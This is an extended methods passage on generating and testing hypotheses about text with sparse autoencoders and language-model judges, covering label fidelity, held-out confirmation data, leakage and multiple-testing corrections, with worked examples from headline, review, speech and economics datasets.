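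Suppose 500 of 1,000 headlines beat their rivals. A feature is active on 100 headlines, and 70 of those won, compared with 430 of the other 900. Its separation score is $0.70 - 0.478 = 0.222$. The concept named by the feature's label is also present in 100 headlines, 95 of which activate the feature. Precision and recall are therefore both 0.95, so $\delta = 0.05/0.9 = 0.056$, and the concept's separation score must be at least $0.222 - 0.056 = 0.167$, allowing for rounding. The score reaches this minimum if the five active headlines without the concept all won and the five inactive headlines with the concept all lost. In that case, 65 of the 100 headlines with the concept won, compared with 435 of the other 900, a gap of 0.167.

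For the protest feature from the earlier example, the guarantee is too weak to show that the concept has any predictive power. The feature was active on 60 of 100 protest headlines and on 10 others, so precision is 0.6, recall is 0.86 and $\delta$ is $0.4/0.9 = 0.44$. The outcome was the share of viewers who clicked, and the feature's separation score was only about 0.008. Under the proposition, the concept's score could therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 0.45, while its true score was 0.01. If no headline is clicked by more than 5 per cent of viewers, rescaling lowers the limit on the difference between the two scores to $0.05 \times 0.44 = 0.022$, still well above 0.008. For a feature with that score, precision and recall would both have to exceed about 0.85 before the proposition could rule out a concept with no predictive power.

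Real labels are often in this position. The headline labels that passed the team's test had separation scores between 0.09 and 0.26, and $\delta$ is 0.18 for a label with precision and recall of 0.84 and a concept found in a tenth of headlines. If the features' scores were similar to their labels', the guarantee would be empty for nearly all of them. The proposition gives a reason to choose predictive features and then label them carefully, but it seldom guarantees anything about a particular hypothesis.

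The experimental evidence for careful labelling is better. For 20 features of restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues generated ten labels each and compared the best-matching label with the worst. The better label predicted star ratings more accurately for 17 of the 20. For one feature, the best label, about disputes over billing or refunds, accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in ratings, while the worst, about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a complaint, accounted for 0.3 per cent. How much predictive power is lost in labelling varies by dataset, however. On the reviews, the largest loss came in moving from features to labels, but on Congressional speeches that step lost none, and on headlines most of the loss had already occurred between the embeddings and the autoencoder's features.

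### Scoring the label

The fidelity score in HypotheSAEs is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why it takes both. They imagine a unit that responds to pets and test it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Their definitions of precision and recall are the same as above, and the F1 values follow from them:

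| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If the correct label for a unit is "pet", recall alone doesn't rule out "animal", which is too general, and precision alone doesn't rule out "dog", which is too specific. Many researchers have nevertheless measured only recall, by showing people the inputs that activate a unit most and asking whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 measures give a correct label a lower score when half of its marks are removed at random, and when its marks are doubled at random. F1, which combines precision and recall, was one of only five measures that passed both tests.

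The choice of test texts can undo this. Correlation also passed both checks on a uniform sample, but it failed the check with extra marks when half the sample came from the most active inputs. Such a sample contains few of the ordinary texts on which an over-general label would produce false positives. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found fairly low F1 scores for 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8 on a measure with this kind of sampling.

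HypotheSAEs computes F1 on 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts, and leaves out texts on which the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature is strongly active on 100 of 10,000 headlines, weakly active on another 100 and inactive on the rest. A label that fits 90 of the strong group and 10 of the weak group has an F1 of 0.90. If it also fits 5 per cent of the 9,800 inactive headlines, that score stays at 0.90, but the 490 extra false positives reduce F1 over the whole collection to 0.26. The published fidelity scores are useful for choosing between labels, which is how HypotheSAEs uses them, but they can't be used directly in Proposition 3.1, which concerns precision and recall over all texts.

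Another approach is to have a language model write texts that fit the label and see whether they activate the feature. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to clinical-trial protocols, compares activations on these texts with activations on texts written for other labels. It also labels features using one set of protocols and tests the labels on another, so a label can't score well just by describing the examples it was based on. Testing on generated texts can miss that a label is too narrow, which is the opposite bias to testing on highly active texts. For example, every passage written for "dog" would activate a pet feature, even though the feature also responds to other pets.

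A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no good label, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that the usual tests can't easily separate the two. This matters less for a hypothesis generator, because a label that describes its feature badly may still lead to a true hypothesis about headlines.

### Five levels of hit

A researcher who reports that a hypothesis "held up" may mean any of five things:

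1. Fit: the label describes what activates the feature.
2. Pattern: the stated relation between concept and outcome holds in new data.
3. Effect: changing the concept changes the outcome.
4. Novelty: experts did not already know it.
5. Use: someone can act on it.

Passing one level doesn't require passing all the levels above it. A well-known effect can be very useful, and a mislabelled feature can lead to a true pattern. But each level needs its own evidence, and a count of hits means little unless readers know which level it refers to.

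One of the hypotheses HypotheSAEs generated about headlines is "asks a question directly to the reader", which it linked to fewer clicks. A version that can fail might be that when two Upworthy headlines for the same article compete and only one asks the reader a question, that headline gets more clicks less than half the time. This version specifies the population, the outcome and the direction, so the judge only has to decide which headlines ask the reader a question.

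To test fit, the researcher checks whether the feature is active on headlines that contain a question addressed to the reader and inactive on the others. The label would fail this test if the feature were active on any question mark, even one inside a quotation. The label would then be too specific, and something like "contains a question" would fit better.

The hypothesis passed as a claim about a pattern in the data. Among headlines kept out of the search, those that the judge marked as asking a question won about 12 percentage points less often than the others (a separation score of −0.12). The difference remained statistically significant after correction for testing 20 hypotheses together. Two rival methods produced nearly the same hypothesis, "poses a rhetorical question", with similar scores. Their agreement makes a quirk of one autoencoder an unlikely explanation, but it isn't independent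 confirmation because all the methods used the same headlines.

A pattern may hold only in the population that supplied the data. Batista and Ross (2024), in *Words that work*, used language models to generate hypotheses about headlines from Upworthy's experiments, then tested some of them on further experiments and on more than 5,000 social media posts. One hypothesis was that mentioning multimedia, such as videos, would influence engagement. Doing so raised engagement in one setting and lowered it in the other, so the hypothesis passed both tests. If it had specified a direction, it would have failed one of them.

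Upworthy randomly assigned packages, each made up of a headline and an image, according to the Upworthy Research Archive's *about the archive*. This random assignment shows that one package drew more clicks than another, but not that a question in the headline was responsible, because the person who wrote the question may also have chosen a different tone or picture, or given away less of the story.

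An experiment that varies the question itself comes closer. The Engaging News Project's *clickbait headlines* showed 2,057 US adults a traditional headline, a question, or a headline that hinted at information it withheld. The questions drew the most negative reactions. That fits the hypothesis, but people do click on headlines they dislike, so a test would have to count clicks.

Even then, turning a statement into a question usually changes other things. "How 'Kooky' is Trump's Keystone Pipeline Proposal?" withholds an answer that a statement would give, and readers may be reacting to that. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) meet the same difficulty in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They increase one feature's activation while a language model writes the variants, to produce, for example, comments at a council meeting that differ in one aspect of civility.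 This tends to shift related features too.

Researchers can use a text's embedding to adjust statistically for everything else in the text, but a good embedding also records the concept they changed. It then predicts perfectly which texts received the change, so no comparable pairs remain. A weaker embedding avoids this but misses some of the unwanted differences. Feldman and colleagues first remove the information about the changed concept from the embedding, then adjust for what is left. In simulations with partly artificial data, this brought the estimates much closer to the true effects. For headlines, a simpler precaution is to write statements that leave out as much information as the questions do.

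The hypothesis mostly fails on novelty. An analysis of about 100,000 headline tests by the web-analytics company Chartbeat, published by MediaShift (2017), had already linked question marks to lower readership. The hypothesis is arguably still partly new, because questions aimed at the reader are a narrower class than the question marks Chartbeat counted. Knowing that a feature of language matters is also different from knowing the direction of its effect, and *The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2024) found that earlier research and industry advice were not always right about direction. Even so, an editor who had read the Chartbeat figures would not have been surprised by the hypothesis.

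In HypotheSAEs, Movva and colleagues tested novelty by adding their 15 successful headline hypotheses to the five from Batista and Ross in a single regression. All 15 still helped to predict the winner, including the one about questions. This shows that the 15 weren't restatements of those five, but not that they were new to people who write headlines. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, had also studied wording in the same archive. Movva and colleagues also asked three computational social scientists to rate whether each hypothesis was clear and whether it was helpful enough to explore further, but didn't ask whether they already knew it.

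The hypothesis is easy to act on, since an editor can rewrite a question in a minute. Another successful hypothesis, that headlines about a woman and her personal journey win more often, doesn't help an editor whose story is about something else. But rewriting questions will increase clicks only if the question itself reduces them, so an editor needs evidence of that effect more than evidence of the pattern. Someone who only wanted to forecast which headline will win could use the pattern as it stands.

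### Labels that pass too easily

Some labels pass the first two levels but are too vague to be informative. One of the rival methods proposed that speeches in Congress differ by party in whether the speaker "addresses a critical national issue", and the difference was statistically significant. Almost any speech could qualify, so the judge has to choose its own criterion, perhaps how heated the speech sounds. The result would then show that the judge's marks predict party, but not what property of the speeches those marks reflect. Hedged labels have a similar weakness. A label for chatbot answers in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an offer of further help, "often as a concluding line", which the chatbot "may" make after declining a request. No answer could contradict either qualification. Researchers can catch much of this vagueness by having two people mark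 the same fifty texts before the test. If they often disagree, the label needs rewriting.

Labels that restate the outcome are harder to catch, because judges mark them consistently and they predict very well. HypoGeniC, a method that prompts a language model for hypotheses, proposed that low-rated restaurant reviews express "disappointment with the overall dining experience". That concept alone accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in star ratings. Mentions of food poisoning, which HypotheSAEs proposed, accounted for 2 per cent because few reviews contain them. The two concepts have almost the same separation score, with drops of 2.4 and 2.3 stars respectively. Ranking hypotheses by how much variation they explain therefore puts disappointment far ahead of food poisoning, even though only the food poisoning hypothesis is informative.

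Movva and colleagues criticise HypoGeniC for hypotheses that restate the outcome, but their own list includes "mentions mediocrity or averageness of food or experience", which is close to a description of a middling rating. Their best single predictor of party among the significant Congress hypotheses is "criticizes government policies or actions". Republicans held the White House and both chambers at the time, so this is close to a description of the opposition party. An otherwise sound label can also include the outcome. HypoGeniC's version of the headline hypothesis is "poses a rhetorical question that may disengage the reader", and a judge who follows it literally has to guess which questions readers will ignore.

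A researcher can screen out hypotheses that only restate the outcome by asking whether a text could have the concept and the opposite outcome without contradicting itself. A headline can ask a question and still win, and a diner can complain about a billing error and still give four stars for the food. But a five-star review that expresses disappointment with the whole experience hardly makes sense, so a restaurant owner learns nothing from hearing that disappointed customers leave low ratings.

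## Holding back data for confirmation

The confirmation set is data that a researcher keeps out of the search and uses to test the resulting hypotheses. Effects estimated from the search data are biased upwards, and the size of the bias is easy to calculate.

### How much selection inflates an effect

A concept's deciding pairs are the headline pairs in which exactly one headline has the concept. If the concept makes no difference, the headline that has it should win half of them. With 100 deciding pairs, chance typically moves the win rate away from 50 per cent by one standard error, which is $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$, or 5 percentage points. A win rate of 66 per cent is more than three standard errors above 50 per cent, and would be strong evidence that the concept makes a difference if someone had named it in advance.

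Now suppose a search covers 1,000 features with no real effect, each measured on 100 deciding pairs. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the largest apparent effect will be about

$$3.24 \times 0.05 \approx 0.16 .$$

The best of these worthless features therefore wins about 66 of its 100 pairs, and the top 20 show an average effect of about 0.12. Overlap between features lowers these figures somewhat, while counting negative effects as well as positive ones raises them. On 100 fresh pairs, the best feature will win 50 on average, which is an effect of zero.

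Features with real effects shrink too. Suppose the true effects are spread around zero in a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and each estimate has standard error $e$. Among features with an estimated effect $x$, the average true effect is then

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\,x .$$

If $s$ and $e$ are both 0.05, a feature with an apparent effect of 0.16 has a true effect of 0.08 on average. A smaller effect in the confirmation set is therefore normal and doesn't mean the hypothesis has failed. With 10,000 deciding pairs per feature, $e$ falls to 0.005 and the estimates shrink by only 1 per cent.

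### Which steps may use which data

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva and colleagues divided their headline pairs into three parts:

| Part | Pairs | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,800 | Train the autoencoders, select features, write labels |
| Validation | 1,000 | Choose the autoencoders' sizes, decide when to stop training |
| Confirmation | 4,400 | Mark headlines for each concept and test the hypotheses |

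Inflated effects come mainly from the steps that use clicks. The team used clicks in the training pairs to select features and clicks in the validation pairs to choose the autoencoders' sizes, so neither set of pairs can confirm a hypothesis about clicks. Training an autoencoder requires only the headlines. If the team had also trained it on the confirmation headlines, without their clicks, a chance pattern in those clicks still could not have affected which features they selected. But the autoencoder would have fitted those headlines unusually well, so any check of its features on them would have been too favourable.

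Keeping the highest-scoring of three candidate labels for each feature is also a form of selection. If all three are equally good, the chosen label's fidelity score will on average be 0.85 standard errors too high. This doesn't matter when researchers use the score only to choose a label, but they should measure fidelity again on other texts if they want to report it.

In political science, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) recommend a stricter rule in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, which is to set the test data aside before any analysis, including preprocessing, and use them only once. The rule is meant for studies where the researcher derives categories from texts and then estimates an effect. They show that using the same texts for both steps causes a problem beyond inflation.

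Their example is an experiment on four people. Two would write about candidates' morals if treated and about taxes if not, and the other two about polarisation if treated and immigration if not. The experimenter treats two of the four at random. Depending on which two, the answers cover either two topics or all four, so the categories a researcher derives from the answers depend on who was treated. The researcher then has no fixed quantity to estimate. Deriving the categories from one set of answers and estimating the effect from another solves this. The same reasoning applies when a sparse autoencoder supplies the categories and the text is the outcome, as in a comparison of two chatbots' answers.

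Some researchers avoid training on their own data. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses autoencoders that others had trained on an outside collection, and treats that training as the step that generated the hypotheses. Exploration can use unrepresentative texts, but the confirmation set has to represent the population the claim is about. However, a general autoencoder may lack the narrow concepts that one trained on headlines would learn.

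### The price of splitting

Pairs used for exploration cannot be used in the test, which reduces the test's power (its chance of detecting a real effect). The table assumes that a tenth of all pairs are deciding pairs for the concept, and that the concept passes if $p < 0.0025$, the threshold HypotheSAEs used for 20 hypotheses. The last column shows the true win rate the concept needs for an 80 per cent chance of passing.

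| Pairs in the confirmation set | Deciding pairs | Standard error | Win rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.050 | 69% |
| 4,400 | 440 | 0.024 | 59% |
| 7,100 (half) | 710 | 0.019 | 57% |
| 14,200 (all) | 1,420 | 0.013 | 55% |

Movva and colleagues made the headline confirmation set large because they would have missed most effects of realistic size with only the 1,000 validation pairs. Rare concepts are hard to confirm even with 4,400 pairs. If only 2 per cent of pairs are deciding, the win rate has to be about 71 per cent for the effect to be detected.

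Enlarging the confirmation set leaves less data for training, and a smaller training set may never produce the right hypothesis. The table does not account for this risk. The headline dataset was already small. A larger autoencoder did not improve the predictions, perhaps because 14,000 headlines were too few to train it.

Egami and colleagues suggest an even split by default. Another option is to calculate how many texts the test needs and use the rest for discovery, but this requires guessing how common a concept is before discovering it. With plenty of data, the split can be uneven in either direction. In the preprint of the same title, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) used only 10 per cent of 113,424 complaints to a US consumer agency for discovery, since about 11,000 were enough to find the main themes. Movva and colleagues did the reverse for restaurant reviews, using 200,000 for training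 and 10,000 for confirmation, because 10,000 already give precise estimates and marking more would add to the cost.

Testing every hypothesis on all the data can be more powerful than splitting it. A researcher who had a list of 1,000 labels before looking at any clicks could test them all on all 14,200 pairs, using a much stricter significance threshold. Under the table's assumptions, this would detect win rates down to about 56.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the split. But the judge would have to make 28 million judgements instead of 176,000. The researcher also couldn't add a hypothesis that came to mind while reading the results, which is much of the point of exploring.

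Economists have compared splitting with the pre-analysis plan, in which researchers list their tests before seeing any data. *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects* (Fafchamps and Labonne, 2017) proposes that an independent third party divide the data and keep the test sample. The researchers develop their analysis on the training sample, revise it in response to colleagues and referees, and publish whatever the final version finds in the test sample. In simulations of realistic settings, this procedure had more statistical power than a pre-analysis plan. A plan can use the whole sample, but only to test hypotheses that somebody thought of in advance. Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder also argued in 2017 for splitting samples to aid discovery. Researchers can still use all the data to test hypotheses they held before the search.

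### Using a confirmation set more than once

It is hard to use held-out data only once. In the second of three experiments on attitudes to immigration, Egami and colleagues sorted people's written answers into topics, labelled the topics using the training half, and then found from the test half that some labels were wrong. Correcting the labels then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they recruited another 1,000 respondents. Two team members independently labelled the new topics before anyone opened the new test half.

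Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who used held-out data both to build a classifier and to test it. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a yes-or-no answer decided by a coin toss. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the answer had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then combined the best 500 into one classifier. Its accuracy was over 63 per cent on both sets, though no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50 per cent on random answers. Cross-validation, which takes turns training and testing on different parts of the data, would not have fixed this, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to score the result.

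Users of sparse autoencoders could easily make the same mistake by testing each hypothesis on the confirmation set, keeping those that pass, and reporting how well they predict clicks in that set. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports that adding its 15 successful headline hypotheses to five from earlier research raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.70, but it measured this on the same pairs used to select the 15. The inflation is probably small, because 15 of only 20 candidates passed and all 20 together had an AUC of 0.69.

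Dwork and colleagues offer a program called Thresholdout that makes limited reuse safe. The analyst never sees the held-out data, only the program's answers:

1. The analyst submits a quantity computed on the training data, such as the share of headlines that both mention surprise and win.
2. The program computes the same quantity on the held-out data.
3. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that it held up.
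4. Otherwise the program returns the held-out figure with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

An analyst whose figures mostly match those from the held-out data learns little about that data, and so can ask a very large number of questions. In the simulation, Thresholdout gave valid estimates of accuracy. In a second version with 20 informative attributes, the analyst could still build a good classifier.

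Thresholdout's formal guarantee requires independent draws from one population and far more data than most text studies have. The theorem's formula requires about 4.5 million held-out examples to answer 20 questions to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence and a budget of one. The simulation used 10,000, with settings looser than the proof allows. Thresholdout is therefore a sensible precaution for a study with 4,400 headline pairs, but it provides no useful guarantee at that size.

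A simpler result from the same paper is that if the analyst has learned only the answers to $k$ yes-or-no questions from the held-out data, the chance of a false pass is at most $2^k$ times its original value. With a pass mark of 0.05, three answers could raise that chance to as much as 40 per cent. A stricter pass mark of 0.0025 keeps it at 4 per cent or below even after four answers.

### Splitting each measurement

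Some collections are too small to divide, or the interesting concept occurs in so few texts that neither half would hold enough of them. Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Data fission*, split each measurement instead of the collection. Let $X$ be a measurement with normally distributed error of known variance, and let $Z$ be random noise with mean zero and the same variance. The analyst explores with one copy and confirms with the other:

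$$f = X + \tau Z, \qquad g = X - \frac{Z}{\tau} .$$

The two copies have zero covariance because $X$ and $Z$ have the same variance, and since the variables are normal, the copies are independent. The parameter $\tau$ controls how much information each copy gets. Suppose $\tau = 1$, the measured effect is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05, and the noise is −0.03. The exploration copy is then 0.07 and the confirmation copy 0.13, each with a standard error of 0.07, as if each came from half the data.

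The two copies are independent only if the analyst uses the correct error variance. If the true standard error is 0.06 and the analyst assumes 0.05, the copies have a correlation of 0.18, and some of the chance error in the first carries over to the second. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) notes that the version for normal data requires knowing this variance in advance, and that the version for negative binomial counts requires a similar parameter.

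Counts with a Poisson distribution are easier to split, because the analyst can toss a coin for each click to decide which copy it goes to. For outcomes such as win or lose, Leiner and colleagues flip some outcomes at random to make the exploration copy. The analyst then uses the original outcomes for confirmation, but has to allow for what the exploration copy revealed about them. In *Discussion of "Data fission"*, Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024) object that the original paper gives little guidance on making this adjustment, and supply some for logistic regression.

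A more basic limitation for headlines is that splitting the clicks gives two independent records of clicks on the same headlines. If the headlines with questions happen to belong to dull stories, they will do badly in both records. Data fission can therefore confirm that these headlines differ in popularity, but not that headlines with questions do worse in general. It is better suited to claims about a closed archive.

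### How held-back data leak

Near-duplicates are the most common leak between training and confirmation data. Upworthy sometimes used the same headline in several experiments, so splitting the data by experiment could still put one headline in both sets. Movva and colleagues made sure that no identical headline appeared in both. A check for identical text would miss a headline that an editor reused with one word changed. Researchers can find these by comparing embeddings, remove the confirmation texts closest to any training text, and run the test again. If the effect drops sharply, duplicates probably accounted for much of it.

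Texts can also be related without sharing wording. Movva and colleagues cut long Congressional speeches into excerpts, kept all excerpts from a speech in the same part of the data, and allowed only one per speech in the confirmation set. But the same senator's speeches can still appear in both parts. One successful hypothesis was that Republicans more often use the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which a few members who manage the chamber's business may repeat every day. Dividing the data by speaker would show whether the pattern holds for members whose speeches weren't used in the search.

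Repeated checks against a confirmation set can be detected from a project's history, but not from the final dataset. Results on the confirmation set improve with each revision, while results on a newly collected sample do not. Logging every access to the confirmation set makes repeated checks easier to detect, and having someone else hold the set sealed prevents them.

The third leak is through the language models that write labels and judge texts. The Upworthy data and several studies of them are public, so they may be in a model's training data. A judge that has memorized which headlines did well may be more likely to mark those as "surprising". A researcher can check for this by asking the judge to pick the winner of each pair, then comparing its accuracy on Upworthy headlines with its accuracy on similar tests published after its training ended. A large drop on the newer tests suggests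 memorization, though a change in readers' tastes could also cause one.

A labeller can also leak information if its training data included the published studies. Those studies used headlines that are now in the confirmation set, so a hypothesis taken from them is not independent of that set. HypotheSAEs reduces this risk by showing the labeller headlines but no clicks. The risk is greater for methods that show a language model which headlines won and ask it why. Rerunning such a method with the winners and losers shuffled is a good check, since a hypothesis that still appears did not come from the data.

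A person can replace the judge where the stakes justify the cost. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) let a language model propose themes that distinguish two groups of texts. They don't assume that a language model can score texts correctly, partly because analysts can't see what text it was trained on. Instead, a person scores the held-out texts without knowing which group each belongs to, so the scorer can't favour the hypothesis, even unintentionally.

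### Fresh evidence for claims about a model

Only some of the new data a language model can produce are fresh evidence for a given claim. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* includes the hypothesis that Grok-4 explicitly asks users for more context, with a gap of 45.6 points over GPT-5. Collecting more answers to the same prompts would average out the randomness in each model's answers, but the gap might not hold for other prompts if these were unusually vague. A proper test needs new prompts from the population the claim covers, and the sample size is the number of prompts, not the number of tokens or answers. If the claim is meant to cover programming questions and casual chat, the new prompts have to include both.

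Confirming a causal claim about a model's internals requires a new intervention. In Anthropic's rhyming example, finding the "rabbit" feature active before a hundred more such lines would show that the pattern is common, but the feature could still be a by-product with no influence on the line. Altering the planned rhyme tests for that influence. The result counts as fresh evidence if the researcher decides on the prediction beforehand and uses couplets nobody has examined. The researcher should choose the intervention's strength on separate couplets, because picking the strength that works best inflates the effect, just as picking the best feature does.

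Retraining can mean training either the autoencoder or the language model again. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose's 2025 paper *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, whose title states its result. If a second autoencoder finds the same feature, the feature is less likely to be an accident of the first one's random starting point. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence against a claim about the language model, because the second autoencoder may have missed the feature.

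A claim about what a training method produces has to be tested on retrained language models. If the claim is that a certain kind of training makes models plan their rhymes, all the couplets from one model amount to a single observation. Further evidence would come from models trained the same way from different random starting points, which is expensive for large models and more practical for small ones. A claim about one released model doesn't require retraining, but it has to be tested again whenever the developer updates the model.

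## Ruling out chance findings and artefacts

A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features gives a researcher 65,536 possible hypotheses about an outcome. If no feature is really related to the outcome and the researcher tests each at the 5 per cent level, about $0.05 \times 65{,}536 \approx 3{,}277$ will look significant by chance. The researcher can avoid most of these errors by holding back a confirmation set, using the other data to choose about 20 features, and testing only those on the confirmation set, but this leaves less data for each step. The alternative is to test every feature on all the data with a stricter threshold for each test.

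An uncorrected search is unreliable even when some of the effects are real. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, by Jacob Carlson of Harvard University, gives the example of an experiment that affects 100 of 10,000 concepts. A researcher who detects all 100 will also wrongly flag about 495 of the other 9,900 by chance, so 83 per cent of the 595 findings will be false.

### Three corrections on ten p-values

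Suppose a researcher tests ten features and gets the p-values 0.0008, 0.004, 0.008, 0.019, 0.024, 0.041, 0.20, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.90. Each p-value is the chance of a result at least that strong if the feature were unrelated to the outcome.

| Correction | Highest p-value that passes | Features that pass | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 6 | Each worthless feature has a 5% chance of passing |
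| Bonferroni | 0.005 | 2 | At most a 5% chance of any false finding |
| k-familywise error rate, k = 2 | 0.01 | 3 | At most a 5% chance of two or more false findings |
| False discovery rate | 0.025 | 5 | On average, at most 5% of findings are false |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Testing ten features with no real effect then produces at most $10 \times 0.005 = 0.05$ false findings on average, so the chance of getting any is at most 5 per cent.

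The k-familywise error rate is the probability of making $k$ or more false findings. Setting $k = 2$ allows one false finding, and the simplest version doubles the Bonferroni threshold, here from 0.005 to 0.01. Ten features with no real effect then produce at most 0.1 false findings per study on average. The chance of two or more is therefore at most 5 per cent, because if more than 5 per cent of studies had at least two false findings, those studies alone would push the average above 0.1.

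The false discovery rate is the expected share of findings that are false. The usual method, from Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, the next with 0.015 and so on. The last p-value to meet its threshold here is the fifth (0.024 against 0.025), so the first five features pass. With ten worthless features, a threshold of 0.024 would let through about 0.24 of them on average, which is just under 5 per cent of the five that passed.

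With 65,536 features, the Bonferroni threshold falls to 0.00000076, which requires an effect about 4.9 standard errors from zero. Tolerating up to four false findings ($k = 5$) lowers the required distance to 4.6 standard errors. For a concept with 440 deciding headline pairs, these thresholds correspond to observed win rates of about 62 and 61 per cent.

Overlap between features complicates these corrections. If ten features were exact copies of one another, the researcher would really be running one test, and the Bonferroni threshold would be ten times too strict. The false discovery rate is only an average across studies. When thirty overlapping features respond to the same chance pattern in the data, they tend to pass or fail together, so one study may have no false findings and the next may have thirty. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or depend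 on one another in a particular way, and Carlson doubts that autoencoder features satisfy either condition.

### Testing every feature at once

Carlson's framework, in the draft of September 2026, uses the k-familywise error rate and takes the overlap into account. It has four steps:

1. Run each text through a language model that comes with a ready-made autoencoder. For each feature, record a 1 if it is active on any token of the text and a 0 if not. This discards the strength of the activation, which researchers don't understand well.
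2. State one hypothesis per feature. In an experiment, the null hypothesis might be that the treatment doesn't change how often the feature appears in people's answers.
3. Test all the hypotheses together with a procedure that Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf published in 2007.
4. Have a language model label the features that pass, using the ten texts that activate each one most, and score the labels on texts held back for this purpose.

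The Romano–Wolf procedure sets its pass mark using artificial results that contain only chance. The program subtracts each feature's average from the data, then draws a random number with mean zero for each person in the experiment and multiplies all that person's results by it. Adding these up over people gives a chance result for every feature. Because the same number multiplies all of a person's results, features that are correlated in the real data are also correlated in the artificial results. With $k = 5$, the program records the fifth-largest chance result, repeats the process many times with new random numbers, and sets the pass mark at the value that the fifth-largest result exceeds only 5 per cent of the time. If at least five features pass, it recalculates the mark with most of them left out, which may let more pass, and repeats this step until no more do.

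Romano and Wolf had analysed their method for a fixed number of hypotheses. Carlson proves that it still works in large samples when the hypotheses far outnumber the texts, provided $k$ is small. Because the theorem doesn't give a maximum $k$ for a particular dataset, Carlson suggests a placebo test. The researcher randomly assigns people to made-up treatment groups and runs the procedure with increasing values of $k$. Every finding is then false by construction, so if there are too many for the chosen $k$, the guarantee no longer holds. In one of Carlson's applications, $k$ could exceed 1,700 before this happened.

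A researcher can test the hypotheses without splitting the dataset, because they come from an autoencoder trained on outside text and the researcher tests all of them. Only the labels need held-out texts, and Carlson sets aside 10 to 20 per cent of the texts for this.

However, Carlson tests feature activations, whereas HypotheSAEs tests an LLM judge's marks. If a feature's label is wrong, a sound finding about the feature therefore becomes a false statement about people's answers. The label scores give limited protection against this. Carlson counts a label as good if a language model that reads it correctly predicts whether the feature is active for more than 75 per cent of held-out texts. For a feature active in 5 per cent of texts, a label that never applies would score 95 per cent. Carlson also defines precision and recall for labels, which would expose this problem, but reports accuracy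 in the applications. The smallest application has only about 30 held-out emails, so such a feature would be active in one or two of them.

### What the framework found in three economics studies

Carlson applied the framework to four experiments from three published studies.

| Experiment | Texts | Features tested | Findings, k = 1 | Findings, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: reading an expert's account | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
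| Inflation: reading a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Reasons for opposing police cuts | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Emails written with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

In the inflation study by Peter Andre and colleagues, some people read an account that blamed the inflation of 2021–22 on pent-up demand after the pandemic. The next day everyone explained inflation in their own words, and Andre's team coded the answers by hand for 16 explanations. Mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 percentage points among those who had read the account, and mentions of an energy crisis fell by 7.9. Carlson's search recovered the rise, since a feature labelled "words like 'consumer,' 'demand,' 'spending'" increased by almost as much. Several features about the war in Ukraine and foreign actors declined, but none specifically about energy did.

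The search also found increases in words expressing greed and in phrases about Joe Biden taking office. Non-experts often blame inflation on greed or on Biden, and Carlson suggests that the account strengthened explanations they already held. The test supports the change in wording but not this reason for it, which would need a separate experiment.

In the news experiment, people read either an article of their choice about inflation or one about tourism in Miami. With $k = 1$, only three features passed, one of them for the word "a" or "an" before "result", and none had a good label. With $k = 5$, there were 17, including mentions of labour shortages, which the original study had not reported. Under the guarantee, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 13 of the 17 are real, but we can't tell which. Carlson recommends choosing $k$ beforehand, or reporting results for a short preset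 list of values such as 1, 5 and 10, but did not preregister these analyses.

Four possible mistakes matter much more among 17 findings than among 162. Carlson shows how to convert the guarantee into a limit on the share of findings that are false. With 162 findings, the researcher could add the next 13 strongest and still be 95 per cent confident that no more than a tenth of the 175 are false. With 17 findings, up to 24 per cent could be false, so the researcher could not guarantee the same limit.

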